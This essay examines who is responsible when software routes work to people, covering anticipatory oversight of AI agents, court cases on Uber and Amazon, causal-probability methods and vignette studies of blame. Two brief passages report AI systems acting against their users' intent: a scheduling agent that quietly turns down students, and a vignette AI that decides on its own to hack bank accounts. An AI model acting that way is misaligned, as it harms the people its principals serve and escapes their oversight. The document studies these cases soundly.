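The replies so far base responsibility on something a person did before the harm, an approach philosophers call tracing. The usual example is a drunk driver who can no longer control his car when he hits someone. He is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Tracing requires that the person had control at some earlier point and could then foresee that kind of harm, and that the earlier choice is connected to the later harm.

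The manager fits this pattern. He could not control the message on the day, but he had set the quota months before. The pharmacist might fit it too, if she was tired from being out until four in the morning.

Sometimes the harm cannot be traced to a clear earlier choice. Suppose the manager set a reasonable quota, and a formula then raised it by two messages a month for three years. No single increase looks like a decision to exhaust anyone. The manager can still be held responsible for failing to review the quota, but only if it can be shown that reviewing it was his job.

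Tracing has a slightly different meaning in the theory of meaningful human control. The two conditions that Longo describes go back to a 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The condition about reasons is called tracking, and a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. The condition that someone responsible understands the system is called tracing.

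A clinic could test the first condition by adding a line about chest pain to the end of a thousand refill requests and counting how many now go to a doctor. If almost none do, the label does not track the reason that matters most.

A router can pass such a test and still fail in a broader way. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose work Baum and colleagues build on, distinguish reasons close to a single action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. In their example, a self-driving car brakes and merges correctly but does not account for its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a router may respond well to each message and to who is free without accounting for the clinic's commitment that nobody should make clinical decisions when exhausted.

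Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track good reasons, not just whatever happens to move the people in charge. A router that faithfully carries out a manager's wish to save money could fail this test. But some good reasons apply to everyone, so tracking them does not show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons belong to a person's role. For example, a manager of pharmacists has a reason to watch their workload that a passer-by lacks.

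The tracing condition is difficult for ordinary routers to meet. The vendor understands the model and the manager understands the staffing, but the pharmacist's mistake came from the combination of the two. If nobody understands that combination, the clinic lacks meaningful human control over its router. The people who decided to use the router without finding someone who understood the combination are responsible for that lack of control.

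### Answering for a policy set in advance

Baum and colleagues develop these ideas for AI agents, and their main example is close to routing. A research-group leader has an agent that sorts her messages, drafts replies, declines meetings, and passes on what needs her attention. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot. Over a week, though, it disproportionately turns down students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved that pattern, and she couldn't detect it from any single refusal.

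Approving an agent's every action would defeat the purpose of having one, and occasional checks of overall patterns are too coarse. Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the person overseeing the agent writes a "normative agenda" before it starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values and commitments it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to a person. Afterwards, the overseer compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. A clinic's agenda might state that a new symptom takes priority over speed, and that a pharmacist who has received fifty messages in a shift gets no more messages that the model is unsure about.

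Their argument about responsibility starts from roles. A driver has a duty to guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during an operation. Someone who lets an agent do her work guards against harm by setting, checking and revising its agenda. When harm occurs, people should ask whether the agenda suited her role and whether she inspected the results as carefully as the risks required. They don't need to show that she foresaw the particular message.

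Baum and colleagues add that she must answer for a harm within her role even if she did everything right. They take this idea, "strict moral answerability", from Kiener. She must give reasons, and she may be able to show that the policy was sound, or that it had a flaw for which nobody could fairly blame her. She can be blamed only if she can show neither. Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to respond to, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Kiener replies that the earlier chance to take precautions was an opportunity.

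Kiener's reply works well for someone with real power over precautions, but less well for a manager who could not hire anyone and had a quota set by his superiors. Baum and colleagues grant that an employer's rules may shape what a person can put in the agenda, which suggests the employer should answer for those rules.

They also set out who is responsible for which failures. If the person in charge wrote a poor agenda, or never read the records, she is responsible. If she did her part but the software could not carry out the agenda, the provider is responsible. Sometimes both are, and Baum and colleagues insist that responsibility "is not a pie", so a larger share for one person does not leave less for the others. The pharmacist's share of responsibility therefore does not excuse the manager or the vendor. She cannot reduce her share by pointing to theirs either, so her defence has to rest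 on her own lack of control and knowledge.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person in charge of one or more agents. They leave out cases where several people are in charge and cases where an institution is, and most clinics fit both descriptions. The account therefore applies most directly to someone like a doctor who runs her own practice. It would also need an addition to cover handlers. In the account, people are entitled to demand an answer if the agenda should protect their interests, as it should for the neglected students. If a clinic's agenda should protect its staff from exhaustion, the pharmacist is entitled to ask why the eighty-first message came to her.

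Baum and colleagues concede that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. But even an agenda that its author ignores would help the pharmacist somewhat, because she could use it to show that the clinic had broken its own rule.

### How courts treat people who assign work

Courts already hold people liable for harm done by those they gave work to, even without the statutes and professional rules on the subject. The most familiar route is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. The claimant must show that the worker committed a legal wrong, that the worker was the company's employee or agent, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the work.

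Gig companies usually dispute the second element. *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the passengers' cases against Uber, lists ways to establish it for drivers who are officially contractors. The company may have kept control over the work, the driver may have appeared to be its agent, or the company may have ratified the wrong by accepting the driver's conduct afterwards. Companies that carry the public face a stricter rule in most states. Their duty to keep passengers safe is "non-delegable", so they are liable for a breach whether or not an employee committed it.

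Ratification comes close to a judgment about routing, because the plaintiffs allege that Uber kept sending passengers to drivers after complaints. One says she reported her driver in September 2022 and Uber did not remove him until July 2024. The court let her claim go forward, but the allegations had not yet been tested at trial. Her claim also concerns what the driver had already done to her, not the risk to his later passengers.

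A clinic that uses a router can be vicariously liable for its staff's wrongs, but that liability does not depend on how it routes messages. If the pharmacist was careless, her employer pays whether her quota was twenty messages or two hundred. If she was careful and the harm came entirely from sending her a message that should have gone to someone else, as with the patient who takes the stairs slowly, the employer is not vicariously liable because she did nothing wrong. A claim must also first prove that the handler did wrong, so it does not protect her from blame.

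Negligent entrustment concerns the assigner's own carelessness. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the claimant must show that someone supplied a thing to a person he knew, or had reason to know, was likely to use it dangerously, and that harm resulted. The knowledge requirement fits routers well. If a system estimates each analyst's errors, as that of Alves and colleagues does, its owner could hardly deny having reason to know which analysts were likely to make them.

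The other elements of negligent entrustment fit badly. A refill request is not a physical object like a car. Claims for negligent hiring, supervision and retention, which the Uber plaintiffs brought alongside entrustment, are closer because they concern workers. But they too require the worker to be unfit, and the pharmacist is good at her job. To hold the manager liable, a claimant would have to portray her as incompetent, arguing that fatigue had made her unfit by the eighty-first message and that the manager had reason to know it.

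In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital owes patients a direct duty of reasonable care in maintaining its facilities and equipment, selecting and retaining competent doctors, overseeing everyone who practises medicine there, and adopting and enforcing adequate rules. The claimant must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem and that its failure was a substantial factor in the harm, but need not show that any particular member of staff was careless.

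An allocation policy is plausibly one of those rules, since it determines who looks after which patient. The English Court of Appeal decided a similar case in 1989, *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*. A hospital split between two sites took about an hour to get a suitably experienced doctor to a woman who had delivered the first of her twins, and the second twin suffered brain damage. The court held the authority liable because either its system for calling doctors was inadequate or staff had operated it negligently. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital whose router sends a patient's message to the wrong queue. It would not by itself make the vendor liable, and a bank or a benefits office owes people different duties than a hospital does.

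### Verdicts on delivery and ride-hailing

Some recent American verdicts appear to blame the company that assigns the work. The best known is *Bradfield v. Amazon Logistics*, in which a van driver for one of Amazon's delivery contractors hit an eight-year-old boy. In August 2024, a Georgia jury awarded $16.2 million and put 85% of the fault on Amazon, 10% on the driver, and 5% on a neighbour who was supposed to be watching the boy.

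According to CVN, which films trials, the jury set the 85% share for negligent training, not for assigning the delivery. It found separately that Amazon controlled the contractor closely enough to be liable for the driver's conduct, as an employer would be. The verdict therefore rested partly on Amazon's control of the work, but nobody had to decide whether Amazon should have given that route to someone else.

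In the ABA Journal's *Lawsuits involving Amazon drivers have brought multimillion-dollar verdicts*, the boy's lawyer said that software can control a worker as much as a manager can, and mentioned an app that grades how safely each driver drives. A defence lawyer replied that giving a cleaner instructions doesn't make you the cleaner's employer, and he doubted that the case would set a precedent. The case has since settled, under an agreement the two sides made before the trial, so no higher court is likely to review the finding.

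Amazon has sometimes stopped contesting liability for its contractors' drivers. Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026) reports that Amazon first denied liability for a contractor's driver in Massachusetts, then agreed to accept liability as the driver's principal. This agreement decided who would pay without any finding about how Amazon organises its deliveries.

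In February 2026, a Phoenix jury came closer to judging an assignment, in the case of a woman who said her Uber driver had raped her during a trip. Trial evidence showed that Uber's algorithm had scored the trip's risk at 0.81 out of 1 and that Uber had dispatched it without a warning, according to JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case*. The jury nevertheless rejected the claims of negligence and defective design. It awarded $8.5 million because it found that the driver had acted as Uber's apparent agent. Uber said it would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026).

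So jurors who saw a router's own warning held the company liable for what the driver did, but did not find it negligent in sending him. Juries don't give reasons, and one verdict is weak evidence. A score of 0.81 also may not mean an 81% chance of an assault, and Uber could argue that cancelling every trip with a high score would put other people at risk. Later cases have left the question open. A second federal jury found against Uber in North Carolina, and *Uber Signals Appeal Of NC Bellwether Loss In Assault MDL* (Fowler, 2026) reports that Uber will appeal that verdict too. Uber settled a third case just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

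A vendor could be held responsible under product liability law, but a claim of this kind against Uber met a different obstacle. Some plaintiffs argued that Uber's app was defective because Uber had chosen not to use a tool that could block risky pairings of driver and passenger. Top Class Actions (2025) reports that the judge dismissed this claim because it concerned Uber's service rather than a product. A vendor that sells routing software to a clinic might find it harder to argue that the software is a service, but the ruling did not concern such a vendor.

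These cases could also tempt companies not to calculate risk scores, since a score that nobody acted on can be used against them in court. Negligence law partly guards against this, because a company can be liable for what it should have known. But that is much harder to prove when the company never collected the figures.

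## Calculating how much of an error the routing caused

Judging an allocation policy means comparing it with the other policies that were available. For a large batch of cases, the comparison is mostly arithmetic. It is harder for a single case, because nobody saw what a different reviewer would have done with it.

### Two reviewers and 200 cases

In this invented example, an office has 150 routine cases and 50 hard ones, and two reviewers who can each take 100. Each gets 2% of routine cases wrong. Reviewer A gets 8% of hard cases wrong, and Reviewer B gets 20% wrong. The manager can choose between two policies.

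| | A's cases | A's expected errors | B's cases | B's expected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 90 routine, 10 hard | 2.6 | 60 routine, 40 hard | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Policy 2 | 50 routine, 50 hard | 5.0 | 100 routine | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Policy 2 swaps B's 40 hard cases for 40 of A's routine ones. Each swap lowers the expected number of errors by 0.12, the difference between 20% and 8%, so all 40 prevent 4.8 errors. Better routing alone would prevent 41% of the 11.8 errors.

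The routing policy also changes which reviewer looks worse. Under Policy 1, B gets 9.2% of his cases wrong and A gets 2.6% of hers wrong, so a supervisor who looked only at totals would send B for retraining, but under Policy 2 the supervisor would send A. A fairer comparison gives each reviewer the same mix of 75 routine cases and 25 hard ones. On that mix, A would make 3.5 errors and B would make 6.5. B is the weaker reviewer, but his error rate is less than twice A's, whereas under Policy 1 it looks three and a half times as high.

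The figure of 41% depends on what Policy 1 is compared with. If the office assigned the cases at random, it would expect 10 errors, only 1.8 fewer than under Policy 1. The best policy the manager could actually have adopted is the better benchmark for judging his choice, but it isn't always obvious which policy that is. Policy 2 gives A five times as many hard cases. If they tire her and her error rate on them rises to 17.6%, Policy 2 would produce as many errors as Policy 1. B would also get no practice on hard cases, which matters if A goes on holiday.

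### Would the other reviewer have got it right?

Suppose B wrongly rejects an applicant whose case was hard, and she asks whether A would have got it right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the quantity she needs, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that both happened. Here the suspected cause is the assignment to B.

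Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much the data can say about it. Assume for now that the office assigns hard cases at random. Out of 100 such cases, B would get 20 wrong and A would get 8 wrong, but nobody knows how far those errors overlap. If A's 8 are all among B's 20, A would have got 12 of B's 20 errors right, which is 60%. If there is no overlap, she would have got all 20 right. Write *a* and *b* for the two error rates on hard cases, with *b* the larger. The probability of necessity (PN) then satisfies

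(*b* − *a*) / *b* ≤ PN ≤ min(*b*, 1 − *a*) / *b*.

With 8% and 20%, the bounds are 60% and 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

If we assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, A would also get 8% of B's errors wrong, so the probability is 92%. If we instead assume that A never errs on a case B would get right, the probability is exactly 60%. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that assumptions of both kinds may fail in practice. Independence seems doubtful here, since a file with missing pages could confuse either reviewer. If the reviewers tend to err on the same cases, the answer lies between 60% and 92%.

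A civil court typically asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning its probability is above 50%. The applicant passes that test even at the lower bound. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked instead whether the suspected cause at least doubled the risk. In this example, it multiplied the risk by 2.5. They show that if the risk more than doubles and assignment was random, the probability of necessity must be above 50%. But it can also be above 50% when the risk doesn't double. If A's error rate were 12%, the risk ratio would be only 1.7 and the lower bound 40%, yet with independent errors the probability would be 88%. An applicant with a good case could therefore lose under the doubling rule.

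Passing the test would show only that the assignment probably made the difference. She would still have to show that someone was careless in making the assignment.

Details of the case can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from measured characteristics of the people in a study, and the same idea works for files. Suppose half the hard cases involve foreign documents, on which A errs 2% of the time and B 36%. The other half involve complicated finances, on which A errs 14% of the time and B 4%. The averages are still 8% and 20%. If the applicant's file had foreign documents, the lower bound rises to 94%. If it had complicated finances, A is the weaker reviewer and the probability could be anything from 0% to 100%.

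*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the method's bounds when researchers know some but not all of the causal relationships. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the method to more than two alternatives, which an office with several reviewers would need.

### When the assignment was not random

Few routers assign cases at random. A router may send B the most difficult of the cases labelled "hard". Under Policy 1, B gets about 8 of his 40 hard cases wrong. At her usual error rate, A would have got about 3 of them wrong. But if these cases were unusually difficult and A would have got 6 wrong, the lower bound drops from 60% to 25%, and the applicant can no longer show from these figures that A would probably have got her case right.

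Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit in which the correction goes the other way. A patient took a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who were not. Calculated from the trial alone, the chance that the drug was to blame is 12.5%. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Half the patients were users, so the non-users who died made up 14 in 1,000 of all patients, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. This means everyone who would have died without the drug was a non-user, so the probability that the patient in the lawsuit would have lived without it is 100%.

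Tian and Pearl contrived these numbers, and real data would rarely be so neat. But an office could use the same method if it assigned some hard cases at random for a month and combined the results with its ordinary records.

The routing's share of an error may be easier to calculate if the alternative to the reviewer was the model. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can often run the model on the cases it passed to a person. Anyone who knows the right answer can then see whether the model would have avoided the person's error. A human colleague can't be tested in the same way. She could look at the file later, but she would probably know that something had gone wrong with it, and she wouldn't be coming to it after the other work she did that day.

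When the model's answers are unavailable too, for example because its owner won't show them to an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above and just below the threshold for sending a case to a person. These cases are nearly alike, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold probably comes from the change of decision-maker. A manager can use this to estimate what would happen if he moved the threshold slightly, but can't learn much from it about cases far from the threshold. The method also covers only one human expert, and it assumes that assigning one case doesn't affect the result of another, which isn't true if reviewers get tired.

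Small samples also make error rates hard to estimate. Policy 1 gives A only ten hard cases. With an error rate of 8%, she has a 43% chance of getting all ten right, and a reviewer with B's 20% error rate would still have an 11% chance. Sending cases only to the best reviewer reduces errors, but it also leaves less evidence about what the others would have done. Under Policy 2, for example, B gets no hard cases, so an office that had always used it would have no record of his error rate on them.

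### Measuring the human contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure something different, namely how much a person adds to what the machine has already determined. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. Write *Z* for the final action and *Y* for the information the machine produced. The human share is

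*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known.

Suppose a machine recommends rejecting half of all applications. An analyst who always follows it has a share of 0%, and one whose decisions are unrelated to its recommendations has a share of 100%. If an analyst agrees with it 90% of the time, whether it recommends rejection or approval, her share is 47%. If she agrees 99% of the time, her share is 8%.

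Douer and Meyer then ask what share a perfectly rational person would have. That share depends largely on how well the person and the machine can each tell the two kinds of case apart, which they call detection sensitivity. In their main example, the human share drops below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's. It rises again if the machine's designers weigh false alarms and misses very differently from the person, because she then has a reason to distrust even an accurate machine. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee her much influence. They also cite the moral crumple zone and warn that a person could face unjustified liability for outcomes she contributed very little to.

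*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions on students. In the first experiment, 60 participants played factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective, while an automated aid showed a red or green signal. Douer and Meyer controlled how hard the rectangles were to judge and how accurate the aid was. A second experiment, with 30 participants, repeated one condition and added an aid that called items defective much more readily.

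| Participant's ability | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, but much quicker to signal a defect | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between predicted and measured shares across the six conditions was 0.98, but a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far off. Participants of low ability with an accurate aid contributed three to four times as much as the model predicted. They overrated themselves and would have done better by following the aid. If a court used the predicted 12% to excuse such a person, it would overlook how often she had overruled an aid that was more accurate than she was. Participants' ratings of their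 own contribution followed the measured values closely, though these ratings depended most on how good participants thought the aid was.

The measure is a limited guide to responsibility. It describes an average over many cases, not a single decision, and the model assumes that the person's abilities don't change, which leaves out fatigue. The measure also doesn't account for whether the action was right, so someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would score 100%.

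The measure's biggest limit for routing is that it captures the machine's influence on the decision but not on who makes it. In the two-reviewer example, the router doesn't recommend a decision on any case, so each reviewer's share would be close to 100%, even though a different assignment would avoid 41% of the errors. The measure would work better for the pharmacist's message, because the label "refill request" suggests an answer and also determines who reads the message.

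### Formulas for dividing responsibility

Other researchers divide responsibility among everyone whose choices affected the outcome. Douer and Meyer describe an older formula that gives each person a 1/(*N* + 1) share of responsibility, where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. Suppose that, in the refill case, any one of the mistakes by the designer, the buyer and the manager would have been enough to cause the harm. The manager's mistake would make the difference only if the other two had not made theirs, so *N* is 2 and his share is a third. Under this formula, he is still responsible even though the harm would have happened anyway. But the formula applies to fixed events, and routing mostly changes probabilities.

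In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) take the probability of the harm given what everyone did and subtract the lowest probability that everyone could have achieved together. They call the difference the attributable value and divide it among the participants using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could be counted.

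In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, which makes a crash certain. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 12%, so there are 88 percentage points of responsibility to divide. The car that was more likely to stop in time gets 64 points and the other gets 24, because a participant with more power to prevent the harm bears more of the responsibility.

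The method can be applied to the manager and Reviewer B. Suppose B could have cut his chance of error on the applicant's case from 20% to 10% by reading more slowly. The lowest achievable chance is A's 8%, so there are 12 percentage points to divide between the manager and B. The manager's choice of B added 12 points given how B read, and would have added 2 if B had read slowly, so the manager gets the average, 7. B's haste added 10 points, and would have added none if the case had gone to A, so B gets the average, 5. If 20% was the best B could do, he gets none and the manager gets all 12.

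This result fits the idea of a moral crumple zone well, because a handler who did her best gets no share of an error that better routing would have prevented. But the calculation requires knowing what her best was. Mu and Najib also say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter, formal test, under which a person is responsible only if she could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. By that test, the manager isn't responsible for the applicant's rejection, since A might have made the same mistake. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) acknowledges that this definition often leaves nobody responsible when a group makes a decision. The test seems a poor fit for routing, where hardly anyone can guarantee an outcome.

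Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some systems have no acceptable division of responsibility at all. They set four conditions:

1. Only those who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility.
2. Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome.
3. At least one participant has a share above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The proof concerns feedback loops between people and AI agents. It gives each AI agent an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is high when the agent often acts outside what its supervisor would approve and forms beliefs that the supervisor can't predict. In a loop with *n* participants, each one's foresight is at most 1 minus the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents, so the shares can't add up to more than *n* times that amount. With three participants and a lowest score of 0.8, the total is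 at most 60%, which leaves at least 40% that nobody can take. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that chains without feedback don't have this problem.

Many routers form one-way chains, though one that learns from reviewers' decisions creates a loop. The theorem's second condition is hard to accept. The paper defines foresight as the probability of the outcome, given what the person did and knew. B had a 20% chance of getting the applicant's case wrong, so neither he nor the manager could bear more than 20% of the responsibility. That would leave at least 60% unassigned even without a loop. Under the same condition, a driver who speeds past a school would bear almost no responsibility for hitting a child, because the chance on any one afternoon is tiny. Simulations of 3,000 artificial systems confirm the mathematics but can't show that the conditions are right.

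The fourth condition is also questionable. It treats responsibility as a fixed amount to share out, which Baum and colleagues deny.

### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

The two-reviewer example shows why causal shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose the office keeps Policy 1 but trains B until he errs on only 8% of hard cases. The expected total falls from 11.8 errors to 7, exactly as it does under Policy 2. Either better routing or better training would therefore avoid the same 4.8 errors. If routing caused 41% of the errors, it doesn't follow that the reviewers caused the other 59%. The 7 errors that remain under Policy 2 may be nobody's fault, since careful reviewers also make mistakes.

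The 41% figure also doesn't depend on what the manager knew. He deserves blame if B's error rates had been available to him for a year, but probably not if B had joined the previous week. He could also deserve blame without causing any extra errors, for instance if he never looked at the error rates and happened to choose Policy 2.

The same is true of B, whose 20% is an average and doesn't show whether he read the applicant's file twice or skimmed it while on the phone. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a classification of the ways people take part in AI decisions, argues that a causal position means little without the ability, information and authority to use it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that, for work that people and AI produce together, a record of who contributed what can't determine who is responsible when a judgment causes harm.

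Causal figures can still rule out some accusations. If A would have made the same mistake, neither B's lower skill nor the manager's choice of B over A caused the applicant's rejection. If the office had no reviewer better than B, the manager can't be at fault for failing to choose one, though he may have to explain why he gave B forty hard cases without training.

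## Experiments on who is blamed and who feels responsible

Whether people will blame the pharmacist for the missed symptom is a separate question from whether she deserves it. The man's family, her colleagues, a disciplinary panel and perhaps a jury will react to what they have heard, rather than calculate a probability of necessity. Researchers usually study such reactions by giving people a short invented story, called a vignette, and asking how much blame each party deserves. Some experiments also let participants raise or cut each other's pay. These studies show how people assign blame, but not whether they assign it correctly.

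### Sharing the work with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people hold an employee more responsible for a mistake when her teammate is an AI. The four online experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, were about a team that processes bank loans. Some participants read that the employee worked with a human colleague, and the others read that she worked with an AI system. In one story, the bank received complaints of discriminatory lending, and an internal audit found the team responsible. The story did not say which member had made the mistake.

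Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the employee. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

| Study | What went wrong | Employee | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Falsified client information | Someone else | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
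| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Loans that clients could not afford | Participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The last column gives the effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In all six comparisons, people gave the employee more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The seriousness of the harm made no significant difference. People reacted to wrong file numbers, which led to some overtime for another team, much as they did to falsified records.

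Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI as less free to act. In Study 2, participants also rated how much autonomy each teammate had, and these ratings accounted for about 44% of the effect. Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not threaten participants' sense of their own worth. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this belief did not predict how they divided responsibility.

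Participants had one fairly good reason to favour one teammate over the other, which is that a machine can't be responsible for anything. Nyilasy and colleagues say they had no good reason, since the story didn't say who had erred. But the slider divided responsibility between the AI and the employee, so someone who thinks machines can't be responsible had to give her all of it, even if he thought she did little wrong. The spread of the answers fits this explanation. In the falsification story, the standard deviation was about 11 points with a human teammate and 23 with an AI. Most people seem to have split responsibility roughly evenly between two humans, but they disagreed about how much to give a machine.

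Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. But the effect appeared in all four, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people did not blame humans more than machines. Their three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently, each either breaking or following a norm. Participants blamed norm-breakers more, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

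The two sets of results are compatible, because Meier and colleagues told participants who had broken a norm and Nyilasy and colleagues did not. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an intermediate case, a survey of almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a human driver and an intelligent car both made mistakes. Respondents blamed the human more. People seem to blame the party at fault when the evidence identifies one, and otherwise to lean towards blaming the human.

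In the refill case, the easiest evidence to find points to the pharmacist. The message is on file with her name next to it, and anyone can see the line she missed. The family might also blame the manager if they knew he had ignored a staffing rule, but they would first have to find out about the rule and his quota.

### Giving the order and carrying it out

A router gives out the work, so it is not quite a teammate. One of the five vignette studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to this situation. In all the paper's stories, someone or something hacks into bank accounts. In one version, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to do this by hacking. In another, the user tells it to hack the accounts.

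Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the same instructions to a human. Participants from Britain and the United States rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. The table gives the average ratings.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Blame for giving it | Who did the hacking | Blame for the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack bank accounts | Human | 87 | AI | 47 |
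| Hack bank accounts | AI | 57 | Human | 87 |
| Make money | Human | 50 | AI | 74 |
| Make money | AI | 26 | Human | 94 |

The same instruction attracted about a third less blame for the order to hack, and about half as much for the order to make money, when it came from an AI. If people think about routers in the same way, a clinic that replaces the supervisor who hands out messages with software will reduce the blame that falls on the router.

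It is harder to say how much people would blame the handler. The humans who did the hacking got 87 and 94. But Carro and Lagnado included no version in which one human instructs another, so their figures can't show whether people blame someone more because her instructions came from a machine. In an experiment they cite by Cheung and colleagues, both parties were human, and participants generally saw the person who carried out the order as the main cause. The person who acts may therefore get most of the blame whether a human or a machine gave the order.

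Hacking a bank is also a deliberate crime, and a person ordered to do it can recognise that it is wrong and refuse. The pharmacist made an honest mistake while doing legitimate work, so the ratings of 87 and 94 probably overstate how harshly people would judge her.

In another of the five studies, the story included the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company never ran the tests. Participants blamed the company heavily in both versions. The average rating was about 78 in the first and not significantly different in the second. Participants blamed the user less than those who had read the story without the company did, especially when he had only asked for money, but their judgments of the AI were almost the same.

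This finding is mildly encouraging for handlers, since it suggests that people blame one human less once they learn what another human did. But the effect might not carry over to handlers, because the user in these stories gave an instruction and a handler receives one.

When the user ordered the hack, participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm than the user was. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have been thinking about the possibility of such attacks in general rather than this particular one. If so, a manager may not persuade people by saying he could not have known about this particular message.

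Blame also depends on how a story describes the software. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which made the plan, and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, this lowered the user's average blame from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed him just as much as before. An accident report that lists the vendor's model, the queue and the quota formula separately might therefore lead readers to blame the pharmacist or the manager less than a report that mentions only "the software".

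### Advice that a person can overrule

Some legal scholars worry that an algorithm will protect the person who uses it from blame. If a judge releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice and he commits another crime, she can point to the risk score, but if she released him against its advice, she has to explain why she ignored it. She would therefore be safest doing whatever the algorithm recommends.

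*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two preregistered survey experiments that tested this idea. Participants read about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation instead of sending him to prison. The offender then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided without advice. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison, so the judge was either following the advice or going against it.

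The first experiment combined two American samples totaling 2,765 people. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9 points more than one who had no advice, and a judge who went against it about 6 points more. They also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge. Advice from a probation officer made about as much difference as advice from the algorithm.

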